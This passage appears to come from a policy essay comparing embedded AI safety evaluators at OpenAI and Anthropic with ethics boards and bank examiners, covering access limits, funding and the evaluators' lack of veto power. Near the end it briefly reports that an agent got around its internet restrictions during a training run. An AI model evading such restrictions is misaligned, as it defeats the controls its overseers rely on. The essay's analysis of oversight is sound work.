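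Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about the conditions. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. OpenAI must approve the staff and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce says this isn't "employee-like" access. It controls its own report and will list any requests OpenAI refuses, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

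This is a serious restriction if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release. The committee may act on what it reads, but the public won't know what Transluce found.

OpenAI also limits what evaluators can learn from its staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but argued that it didn't meet Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety group, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

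Employees may also hesitate to speak freely. Before the announcement, OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety, and two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information. An outsider can't easily tell who is right, but the remaining staff might reasonably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

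Time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. It's doubtful that those investigators had "sufficient resources" in Helsinki's sense.

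### Who can refuse, and who pays

| Review | Who outside the project can refuse permission in advance? | Who pays the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| Research on people under the Common Rule | The review board | The institution, or the sponsor if it uses a commercial board |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | The grant program, which can withhold money | The university, whose faculty serve on the panel |
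| EU real-world tests of high-risk systems | A national authority | A public body does the review |
| Frontier models under the EU AI Act | Nobody, though the Commission can order a withdrawal later | A public body does any official evaluation |
| White House accord | Nobody | Left open |
| METR at Anthropic | Nobody | METR is a nonprofit that has relied mainly on donations |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Nobody | Anthropic |
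| Transluce at OpenAI | Nobody | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

None of the embedded evaluators can stop a company from training or releasing a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

Whether a company pays its reviewer matters less than whether it chooses the reviewer. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel isn't perfect. Fees from US national banks fund the federal agency that examines them. But a bank can't choose its examiners or limit what they see, and the agency can order it to stop an unsafe practice. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast,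 chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms.

Giving these evaluators a veto raises reasonable objections. Nobody elected METR or Apollo, and a small nonprofit may not have the staff to judge every model quickly. Schneider's complaint about medical boards could also apply, because an evaluator would get the blame for a disaster but not for delaying a cure. A public authority would have a better claim to the power, since voters can replace the people who oversee it. It would still need experts, and many of them work for the companies it would regulate.

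Until such an authority exists, companies could at least copy the monitoring boards. The evaluators already see confidential data while a project is under way, as a monitoring board does, but Transluce's published terms don't specify any result that would require OpenAI to stop. OpenAI and METR could agree before a training run that OpenAI will stop the run if an agent gets around its internet restrictions, and will resume only once METR is satisfied with the fix. OpenAI did stop a run for that reason in September, but it made that decision itself and can resume whenever it chooses.
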